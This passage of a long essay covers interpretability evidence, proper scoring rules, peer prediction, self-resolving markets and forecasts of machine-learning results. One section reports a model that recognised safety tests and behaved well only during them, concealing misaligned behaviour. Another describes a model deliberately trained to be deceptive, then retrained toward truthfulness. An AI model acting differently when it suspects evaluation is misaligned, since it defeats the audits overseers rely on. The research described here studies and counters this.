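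Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations out of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the fourth found 43%. The 71% figure alone couldn't have distinguished the better design from the others. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

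### Four tests of an attention head

If one score is weak evidence, a natural response is to combine several kinds of test. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion adjustable numbers, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. For each head or small set of heads, Quirke looked for four properties:

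- necessity: ablating the head damages the model's answers to one kind of problem more than to others;
- decodability: a probe can read the kind of problem, or the operation it calls for, from the head's activations;
- repair: putting back the head's original activations on the same prompt undoes the damage;
- transfer: moving its activations into a prompt that calls for a different operation makes the model carry out the original one.

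The clearest case is a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract times. Ablating them made the right answer about 6.5 times less probable, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of problem. Task information could be decoded from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from this that the leading head signals the model to add.

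Quirke then moved the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the answer that addition would have given became about 3.4 times more probable. But activations from another subtraction prompt made the addition answer about 3.8 times more probable. The patch had moved some general context from one prompt to another, with no sign that it carried addition in particular.

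Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that had the first three properties, and none passed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect, some made the intended answer less probable, and others did no better than a control.

These failures don't show that the heads carry no operation. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The method worked when a prompt left the task open. In that setting, adding a known task direction raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80%, but the same direction did nothing when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small model that Quirke trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention could override the instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. The transfer tests on heads also had to override an explicit instruction, so they may have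 failed because the method is too weak for that. A head might also help select addition only in combination with other components, in which case moving it alone would fail.

None of the four properties entails another, so logic doesn't require a person to be more confident in one than in another. Her credence that a head has all four can't be higher than her credence in the least likely one. She can't easily say how much the first three should raise her confidence in transfer, because calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often heads that carry a portable operation pass the first three tests, and Quirke found no such head. The eight cases do show that a head can pass those tests and fail the last.

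### Useful without being unique

Many researchers would reply that they never needed to know the mechanism. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging a method by a proxy task, an objective test chosen because success on it would indicate progress towards a real goal.

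Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model was good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed, in time for an audit before release, that the 0% result couldn't be trusted, whether or not the direction was the model's only representation of being tested.

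The team's own work on sparse autoencoders also supports the reply. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders could rebuild activations, and later found it unclear what those improvements meant. They learned more by testing a prediction that could fail. If autoencoder features were closer to what the model uses, a probe built on a few of them should work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't.

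Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the proxy task but fail elsewhere. In the Anthropic example, the intervention supports the claim that subtracting the direction reveals misaligned behaviour in these tests. Anyone who takes 8% as the rate at which the model would misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test also has to assume that the subtraction removed that suspicion and changed nothing else relevant. Lin and Liu want authors to state such assumptions about what a direction does inside the model.

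The pragmatic reply is strongest when people can test a tool on the job it will do. If a probe keeps catching harmful requests over months, people can come to trust it, even if nobody knows whether the model uses the direction that the probe measures. The reply is weaker when the tool has to work in conditions that nobody can test beforehand, because people then need both past success and some reason to think that the same internal process will be at work.

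## How confidence is scored, with and without a known answer

A researcher who gives a separate credence to each claim about a model tells her colleagues more than a bare "yes" would, but her numbers may still be bad. The easiest way to check them is to wait until the claims are settled, meaning that people have established the answers by a procedure they agreed on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes its questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, because an outside party records each outcome and no language model has to judge it. Few claims about language models are settled this cleanly, and some may never be settled.

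### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between credences and outcomes. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to the correct answer. That logarithm is never above zero, so the table reverses its sign to make lower scores better under both rules.

| Credence in the claim | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
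|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single claim never exceeds 1, but a person who holds one false claim with a credence of 1 gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, however good the rest of her record is.

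Both are proper scoring rules, so they reward honest reports. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. If her credence is p and she reports r, the penalty she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as one whose penalty is the gap between report and outcome, without the square. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she reported 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reported 1, so this rule would reward her for turning every credence into a yes or a no.

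### Twenty claims

Suppose a researcher gives ten claims a credence of 0.8, and seven turn out to be true. She gives another ten a credence of 0.3, and three turn out to be true. Her penalties add up to 7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.2 for the first ten and 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.1 for the rest. Dividing the total of 4.3 by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.215.

That score combines three quantities:

- Base-rate uncertainty measures how hard the claims are for someone who knows only what share of them is true. Half are true here, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
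- Discrimination measures how far her credences separate true claims from false ones. The shares of true claims in her two groups, 0.7 and 0.3, each differ from the overall share by 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04.
- Calibration error measures how far each group's share of true claims is from the credence she gave. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the average of their squares is 0.005.

The Brier score is the uncertainty minus the discrimination plus the calibration error, or 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.215. The table compares her report with three others on the same claims.

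| What she reports for the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.215 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

If she rounds her credences to 1 and 0, she scores worse than someone who answers 0.5 every time. That person's answers are perfectly calibrated but useless, so calibration alone is a poor test of judgement.

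Defenders of yes-or-no belief can fairly object that the second row scores a "yes" as a credence of 1, although someone who says "yes" doesn't claim to be certain. If we count correct answers and treat any credence above 0.5 as a yes, both reports get 14 out of 20. A reader who learned from experience that about 70% of the claims she says yes to are true, and about 30% of those she says no to, could replace her answers with 0.7 and 0.3 and score 0.21, slightly better than her own credences.

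The objection works so well here because she used only two credences. Suppose instead that she says yes to 20 claims. She gives ten of them a credence of 0.9, and nine of those are true. She gives the other ten 0.6, and six of those are true. A reader who sees only her yeses can do no better than assign 0.75 to every claim, which scores 0.1875. Her credences score 0.165, because they show which yeses to trust more. So the case for scoring credences depends on whether people can tell their stronger opinions from their weaker ones.

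### How many claims it takes

The researcher's 0.8 may have been exactly right. Someone whose claims at 0.8 each have an 80% chance of being true will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) for n independent claims. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap between the stated confidence and the fraction of true claims seriously once it reaches two standard errors. With every claim at 0.8, that takes 64 claims for a gap of 0.1 and 256 for a gap of 0.05.

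Her 20 claims are too few even to show that she did better than someone who answered 0.5 throughout. Her advantage in Brier score is 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.05. She would need roughly nine times as many claims, with the same pattern of results, for the advantage to reach two standard errors. This is broadly in line with the estimate in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

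These figures assume that the claims' outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of claims about language models. Suppose a researcher predicts whether each of 12 models acknowledges hints more than half the time, and the same classifier is used to score all 12 predictions. If the classifier is lenient, most of the claims could come out true together. If 64 claims come in eight groups of eight, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 64 claims carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, since 64 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 14. Few researchers have probably made enough separate predictions about models for anyone to judge their calibration.

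### Who decides which claims get settled

A long record can still mislead if some claims are more likely to be settled than others. Suppose a researcher gives 100 claims a credence of 0.8 and 80 are true. Other teams expose all 20 false ones, because failed results attract attention, but confirm only half of the true ones. Of the 60 settled claims, 40 are true, or 67%, so she looks overconfident even though 80% of all the claims were true. If she expected this and wanted a good Brier score, she would do best to report 0.67.

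*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser loses nothing by reporting a probability of zero. The same problem affects forecasts of a global catastrophe.

Not every claim has to be settled, however. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if the answer might not be checked, since this reduces the expected penalty by the same factor whatever a person reports. One could ask researchers for their credences in ten findings and replicate only one. The chance of a check must not depend on whether the finding is true, and choosing at random is the simplest way to ensure that. For claims that a laboratory could test in a few weeks, random replication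 seems the most promising approach, because it requires no assumptions about what researchers believe about one another.

### Fixing the test in advance

People can also influence the score by deciding what a claim meant after they see the results. The usual safeguard is preregistration, where researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after a large 2015 project repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

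In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration matters even more for experiments on language models, because trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of choices, including the model family, the instructions, the subject of the questions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could therefore select three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and report only those, and readers would think the result was robust.

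A credence of 0.7 in "language models show anchoring" would therefore get a good or a bad score depending on which combination someone picked afterwards. To score it properly, people have to record the credence together with the test that will settle the claim. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, settings, full prompts and rules for excluding responses, and, if a language model grades the answers, that model's version and prompt too. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, since someone who tried fifteen prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected answer.

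The simulation shows how much results can vary, but not how often researchers exploit that variation. Preregistration also can't fix a bad test. If the registered classifier counts every mention of a hint as an acknowledgement, it will answer the question consistently, but people who meant something stricter by "acknowledgement" will have little reason to accept the answer.

### Scoring a claim through a linked test

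Some claims have no test that everyone would accept as final. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.6 that a model has a general way of recognising when someone is testing it. A team is about to test whether a probe that detects such recognition in old tests also works on a new kind. She thinks the probe has a 0.9 chance of passing if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. She should therefore forecast a pass with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the probe passes, her Brier penalty is 0.34², or about 0.12, and her credence in the claim rises to 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82. If it fails, the penalty is about 0.44 and her credence drops to about 0.18.

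This scores her forecast of the test, which depends on three opinions. A colleague whose credence in the claim is 0.2 might think the probe has a 0.9 chance of passing if the claim is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. He also forecasts 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, so he gets the same score. If the probe passes, his credence would rise to 0.27.

The two could agree beforehand that the chance of a pass is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. He would then forecast 0.42, and a pass would give him a Brier score of 0.34 and her a score of 0.12. Under that agreement, the Brier score is a proper score for their credences in the claim itself, because each credence corresponds to exactly one forecast. But their forecasts differ by only 0.24, while their credences differ by 0.40. If the test passed 90% of the time when the claim is true and 85% when it is false, like the explanation scores that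 random networks can match, their forecasts would be 0.88 and 0.86. They would need a very large number of such tests to show which of them had the better credence.

If people can't agree on the chances, a method called choice-matching rewards them based partly on other people's answers. In Lehmann's example, respondents say what share of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, then forecast whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Each respondent's reward depends partly on their own milestone forecast and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic who expects other sceptics to forecast the milestone best therefore has a reason to answer the 2100 question honestly, since that places them in the same group.

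The method requires that people see the same link between the two questions. A study in Warsaw paired residents' willingness to pay for new solar panels with how much they would donate to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people willing to pay more for the panels would also donate more, and as many as 25% thought they would donate less. Researchers who disagree about what a model's test results show could easily be as divided.

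### Paying people to predict one another

The remaining methods score people by comparing their answers with other people's. In the simplest, two players see the same picture and win if they describe it with the same word. Lehmann notes that someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should say "lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species. The method therefore reveals common knowledge at best.

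Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, tries to reward people for what they know individually. Suppose two researchers separately check whether a feature inside a model is what its label says. Both start with a credence of 0.5, and each check gives the right verdict 80% of the time. The method then works as follows:

1. Each researcher privately reports a verdict, favourable or unfavourable.
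2. The organiser works out what the verdict implies about the other person's. After a favourable result, the researcher's credence in the label should be 0.8, and the chance that her colleague also found in its favour is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After an unfavourable result, it is 0.32.
3. The organiser scores that number as a forecast of what the colleague reports, and pays more for a lower penalty.

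If the colleague is honest, a researcher with a favourable result expects a Brier penalty of 0.22 for reporting it and 0.35 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. Nobody has to find out whether the label is correct, but the organiser has to know the two researchers' starting credence and how reliable the checks are.

But dishonesty can also be an equilibrium. If both researchers always say "favourable" without checking anything, the forecast of 0.68 always favours the correct outcome, and each gets a penalty of 0.10. They score better than they would by reporting honestly, even though their reports are useless.

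Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a group that earned a flat fee was more truthful. The setup favoured the flat fee because players already had the information, so honesty took no effort. Research does take effort, and a flat fee gives people no incentive to put it in.

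The method can also fail because of how it is designed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language-model agents for economic theory, reports an attempt to reward honest grading this way. The statistic used to score each grader was independent of what that grader had seen, so a grader who always gave the same grade would do at least as well as an honest one.

Another approach, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, so the organiser doesn't need to know their starting credences. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers collected both kinds of answer, but to measure how well researchers could predict one another's opinions. In most experiments on the truth serum, participants aren't told how the payments work, only that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works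 fairly reliably. This is evidence of how people act when they believe the promise, and they would probably act the same way if the payments weren't calculated with the truth serum.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use a simpler version that people can understand. They recruit forecasters with good records, split them into two separate teams, and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best guess at that team's median should be her best guess at the truth.

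The method doesn't guarantee careful research. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they can match her only by doing it too. They have reason to do it only if the prize is worth the effort and everyone who does the research expects to reach the same answer.

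Someone who has information that the other team lacks has a reason to ignore that information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery will hardly move her team's median unless she convinces many teammates.

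Karger and colleagues' first experiment used questions whose answers would become known, so that they could check accuracy. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. The second could win prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. The third could win the same prizes by lottery.

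| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The figures are medians on a standardised scale, and lower is better. Both scored groups did significantly better than the lottery group on both measures. On the main measure, the central forecast, the two scored groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). On the second measure, which included how uncertain people were, the reciprocal scoring group did significantly worse than the other scored group (p = 0.03). This matters for anyone who wants to use reciprocal scoring for credences, because a credence expresses uncertainty.

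Lehmann also points out that the participants were members of the public predicting a panel of experts, not two equal teams predicting each other. They may have treated the experts as the nearest thing to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that people work harder when they have a respectable target to match, but weaker evidence that two teams of equals would keep each other accurate.

In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams totalling about two dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check how accurate the estimates were, because the United States didn't adopt each policy in turn with everything else held fixed. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they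 had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Self-resolving markets

Wanting to match one other person's credence doesn't give someone a good reason to report their own. In the example of the two researchers, the one with a favourable result has a credence of 0.8 in the label. Her colleague has a 0.68 chance of also reaching 0.8 and a 0.32 chance of reaching 0.2, so she should expect his credence to be about 0.61 on average. If he reports honestly and she wants her report to be close to his, she should report 0.61 instead of her own 0.8.

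The problem shrinks if the other person knows more. If he had the results of five such checks instead of one, she should expect his credence to be 0.74, and with ten checks 0.78. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build their method on this idea:

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one of their own.
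2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the missing answer, because the person who made it could draw on everyone else's.
4. Each earlier participant earns a reward for moving the forecast closer to the last one. The final few get a flat fee, since too little new information arrived after them.

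A participant's reward is her improvement in logarithmic score over the previous forecast, averaged over yes and no using the last forecast as the weights. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5, a participant moves it to 0.7, and the market closes at 0.9. She earns 0.9 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.25. If it closes at 0.3 instead, she loses 0.26. People who all repeat the same forecast earn nothing because they don't improve on it, which removes the incentive that made the two researchers say "favourable" every time.

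Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions. Everyone is rational and cares only about average winnings. Everyone starts from the same credences and knows that the others do. Different pieces of private evidence always lead to different credences. Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. Nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

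The second and fourth assumptions are doubtful for claims about language models. Sceptics and enthusiasts start with different credences, and researchers often study the same few open models with the same tools.

Lehmann reports a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij comparing markets that closed at random with ordinary ones. Participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn from random draws. Both kinds of market were equally accurate, but so few participants passed a comprehension check that they may not have realised the markets differed. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions none of the self-resolving ones beat chance.

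### Agreement on a mistake

All these methods could reward people for being wrong together. Suppose the two researchers who check a feature's label both copy the verdict of the same faulty classifier instead of doing their own checks. Their reports always match, so each gets a penalty of 0.10 under the original form of peer prediction, compared with an average of 0.22 for independent, honest work. A third researcher who knows the classifier is faulty still does best by copying it.

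In a self-resolving market, a participant who corrects the others' forecast has some chance of being rewarded. Suppose a classifier has led everyone to a forecast of 0.9, and she moves it to 0.3. If later participants accept her reasons and the market closes at 0.3, she earns 1.03. If they ignore her and it closes at 0.9, she loses 0.79. She should make the correction only if she thinks her chance of persuading them is more than about 43%. If the market were scored against a known answer, her reward would depend on whether she was right.

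The Covid-19 experiment shows that this is a real danger. The forecasters who agreed closely on policies also predicted total American deaths, which could be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. They made these forecasts in August 2020, though, when the disease was new. The two teams could also read the same published models and news, so their agreement on policies could reflect shared sources as easily as accuracy.

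Forecasters have also shared errors about AI. *The extinction tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that used reciprocal scoring for some of its prizes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters in that tournament gave low probabilities to scores that language models later achieved. Anyone who foresaw those scores would have made a worse forecast by matching either group.

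A shared error would spoil any judgement by experts, including an ordinary vote. But paying people to match the majority also gives them a reason to hide a minority opinion, which ordinary voters don't have. Agreement under these methods therefore deserves less weight than the same agreement among people who had no reason to seek it.

### What newer experiments add

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods, concluded that evidence on whether they make people more truthful is "limited and generally weak", and doesn't yet recommend them for science or policy. Many are too complicated for participants to understand, so their incentives can't guide participants' answers.

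Simple methods have produced the better results. In 2025, Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring, which compares each person's forecast with the group's combined forecast, on unlikely events. It improved accuracy over unscored forecasts by about as much as the Brier score did. In another experiment that year, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee had people guess which of two boxes was the right one. Participants could do an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from the right box. Those who bet on the answer did the most work, those who bet on what others would choose did less, and those with a fixed payment did the least. This supports the idea that people work harder for a peer-based reward than for a fixed payment. However, a closely related method had no effect on honesty in a separate study.

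Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid the problem of comprehension by applying peer prediction to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second model, the expert, predicts the answer of a third, the target, before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is the increase in the log probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer, so the source scores zero if its answer doesn't change the expert's prediction.

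Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions from 85 fields and checked the results against correct answers that the scoring didn't use. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, teaching it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Language models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

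This is the strongest recent evidence that a score can favour the truth without access to it. But the experiments tested models' answers to questions with known answers, not researchers' credences in claims that nobody can settle. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared starting credences the biggest barrier to practical use, and prove that it is unnecessary when the group is large and varied enough. Their rule doesn't solve the problem of the faulty classifier. If two participants copy a classifier that is equally likely to give either verdict, each report predicts the other perfectly and scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Two honest researchers whose separate checks are right 80% of the time would score about 0.07 each on average.

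*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes to settle bets with evidence instead of opinions. People who bet on which of two language models is better would also submit test questions, and the results on those questions would decide the bet. A language model would act as judge, and in some cases participants would put down a deposit that they could lose. Such a market would show people's reasons as well as their opinions. But it would also let people with money on the outcome help choose the test, a freedom that preregistration is meant to remove. Organisers could fix the questions before betting opens, but participants could then no longer add evidence as they found it.

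## How well researchers and models predict machine-learning results

Scoring people's credences is only worthwhile if the credences contain some information. A researcher could report honest, carefully considered credences and still predict results no better than chance. Several teams have directly tested whether credences are informative by asking researchers, language models, or both for predictions before anyone saw the results.

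### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI methods. One pair was two ways to jailbreak a model, or get it to break its rules. The researchers took the ideas from conference papers, left the results out of the descriptions, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one.

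Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics. The groups judged 45 pairs in total, and each person spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%). Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search engine for papers. This model was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%).

With 45 pairs the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the researchers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, and the top of that range would be useful skill. Random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 right about 4% of the time. The full test set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that success is predictable, because the trained model was right 77% of the time with a standard error of only about 1 point. The 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues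 call them a challenging subset in one place and a sample from the test set in another. If they were chosen for difficulty, 48.9% understates how well researchers do on ordinary pairs.

Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each vote helps to make the majority. The researchers therefore shared some opinions, though not strong ones, and these opinions were not noticeably correct. One may have been a preference for mathematically complex ideas, since the researchers were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea failed.

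Wen and colleagues also report 60.0% accuracy for the best researcher on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance. But they chose the best researchers by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best scorer would be right about 69% of the time on average, so the 60.0% isn't evidence that some of the experts had real skill.

These results don't measure calibration, because the researchers gave only binary answers. Two researchers could have cast identical votes even if one was 0.55 confident in every choice, which would have been close to calibrated, and the other was 0.9 confident, which would have been badly overconfident. The researchers also earned a fixed $50 for completing a topic, so they had no financial reason to try hard.

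Language models without the special training did no better than guessing, according to Wen and colleagues. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. But they asked the model about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and marked it wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% under this rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had a little knowledge. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, later found that GPT-5 was right about 61.1% of similar pairs, while a far smaller model trained on past results reached 77.1%. In both studies, training on past results made the large difference.

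The trained models may have learned what published winners look like. To check, Wen and colleagues tested their model on 33 pairs from an unpublished project, in which researchers had spent about 103 hours implementing each new idea. The model was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

### How much an idea changes the score

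In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading language models for numerical predictions, which can show how much better one idea is than another, not just which is better. They used eight small machine-learning tasks from past competitions, such as recognising toxic comments and predicting New York taxi fares. For each task, three of the models proposed changes to a working program, half intended to raise its score and half to lower it. The same three models then implemented the changes and trained the resulting programs, which left 269 usable ideas with known results.

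Each of the five models then received the task, the program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, one idea was to add a column showing whether the giver's username was known. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. In a task to identify dog breeds, another idea was to restrain one part of the program ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

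| Model | Direction right | R² | Reported slope | R² divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the two lie exactly on a sloping straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. (The last column is arithmetic on the two before it.)

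About 43% of the ideas raised the score, so someone who always predicted a fall would get the direction right at most 57% of the time. All five models did better than that. Their forecasts also estimated the size of the change. A yes would not have distinguished the pizza idea, with its forecast gain of 2.96σ, from another that Opus 5.5 expected to gain only 0.03σ, and a team that can run only one experiment needs to know which idea is expected to gain more. Bansal and colleagues estimate that if predictions and outcomes followed a bell curve, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would gain about 70% as much as the best idea available.

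The figures would probably be lower in everyday research. Half of these ideas were proposed because they were expected to fail, and researchers rarely propose such ideas. Including them spreads out the outcomes and makes them easier to tell apart. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so its record on one kind of problem is weak evidence of how far to trust it on another.

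### Whether the models underestimate effects

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate how much an idea will change the score. For each model, they fitted a line to the predicted changes against the actual changes, and every slope was below 1. For Opus 5.5, an actual gain of 2σ corresponded to a predicted gain of about 1.2σ.

That describes the data correctly, but it doesn't show that the models should have predicted larger changes. Suppose a forecaster can tell which of two groups an idea belongs to. Ideas in the good group are equally likely to change the score by +2 or 0, and ideas in the bad group by 0 or −2. Her best predictions are +1 for the good group and −1 for the bad one. They are calibrated, because the average outcome in each group equals her prediction. Yet whenever the score changes, she has predicted only half the actual change, and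 a line fitted to her predictions as a function of outcomes has a slope of 0.5. Doubling her predictions would raise the slope to 1, but she would then be wrong by 2 half the time and right the other half, which raises her mean squared error from 1 to 2.

The slope falls below 1 because it starts from the outcome, which a forecaster doesn't have. To find out whether her predictions are too large or too small, one has to start from the prediction and ask what happened on average. The two slopes are related. Write C for the covariance of predictions and outcomes, which measures how far they vary together, and V for a variance. Then

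slope of predictions on outcomes = C / V(outcomes),

slope of outcomes on predictions = C / V(predictions),

R² = C² / (V(outcomes) × V(predictions)).

R² is therefore the product of the two slopes. A calibrated forecaster has a second slope of 1, so her first slope equals her R² and is 1 only if her forecasts are perfect. In the example, her first slope and R² are both 0.5.

By this standard, Opus 5.5 should have a reported slope of 0.49. Its reported slope was 0.61, which makes the second slope 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When it predicted a gain of 1σ, the actual gain was about 0.8σ on average, so its predictions were somewhat too large. The other four models' predictions were also too large, and Kimi K3's were the furthest off in this way.

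The 0.80 comes from dividing two rounded results from Bansal and colleagues, who don't report the figure themselves. Those results pool eight tasks, and the figure could differ from task to task. If the 269 ideas were independent and equally hard to predict, the standard error of the 0.80 would be about 0.05. But some ideas build on others, and a few very large changes strongly affect the result, so the real uncertainty is greater. Bansal and colleagues have released the data, so anyone can fit the second line directly.

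Random variation in training doesn't explain the result. Each idea ran only once, and *TasteVal* (2026), which has models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, notes that even a correct implementation of the same description can give slightly different results each time. This noise lowers R² and flattens the reported slope, but it leaves the second slope about the same because noise in the outcomes averages out across experiments with similar predictions.

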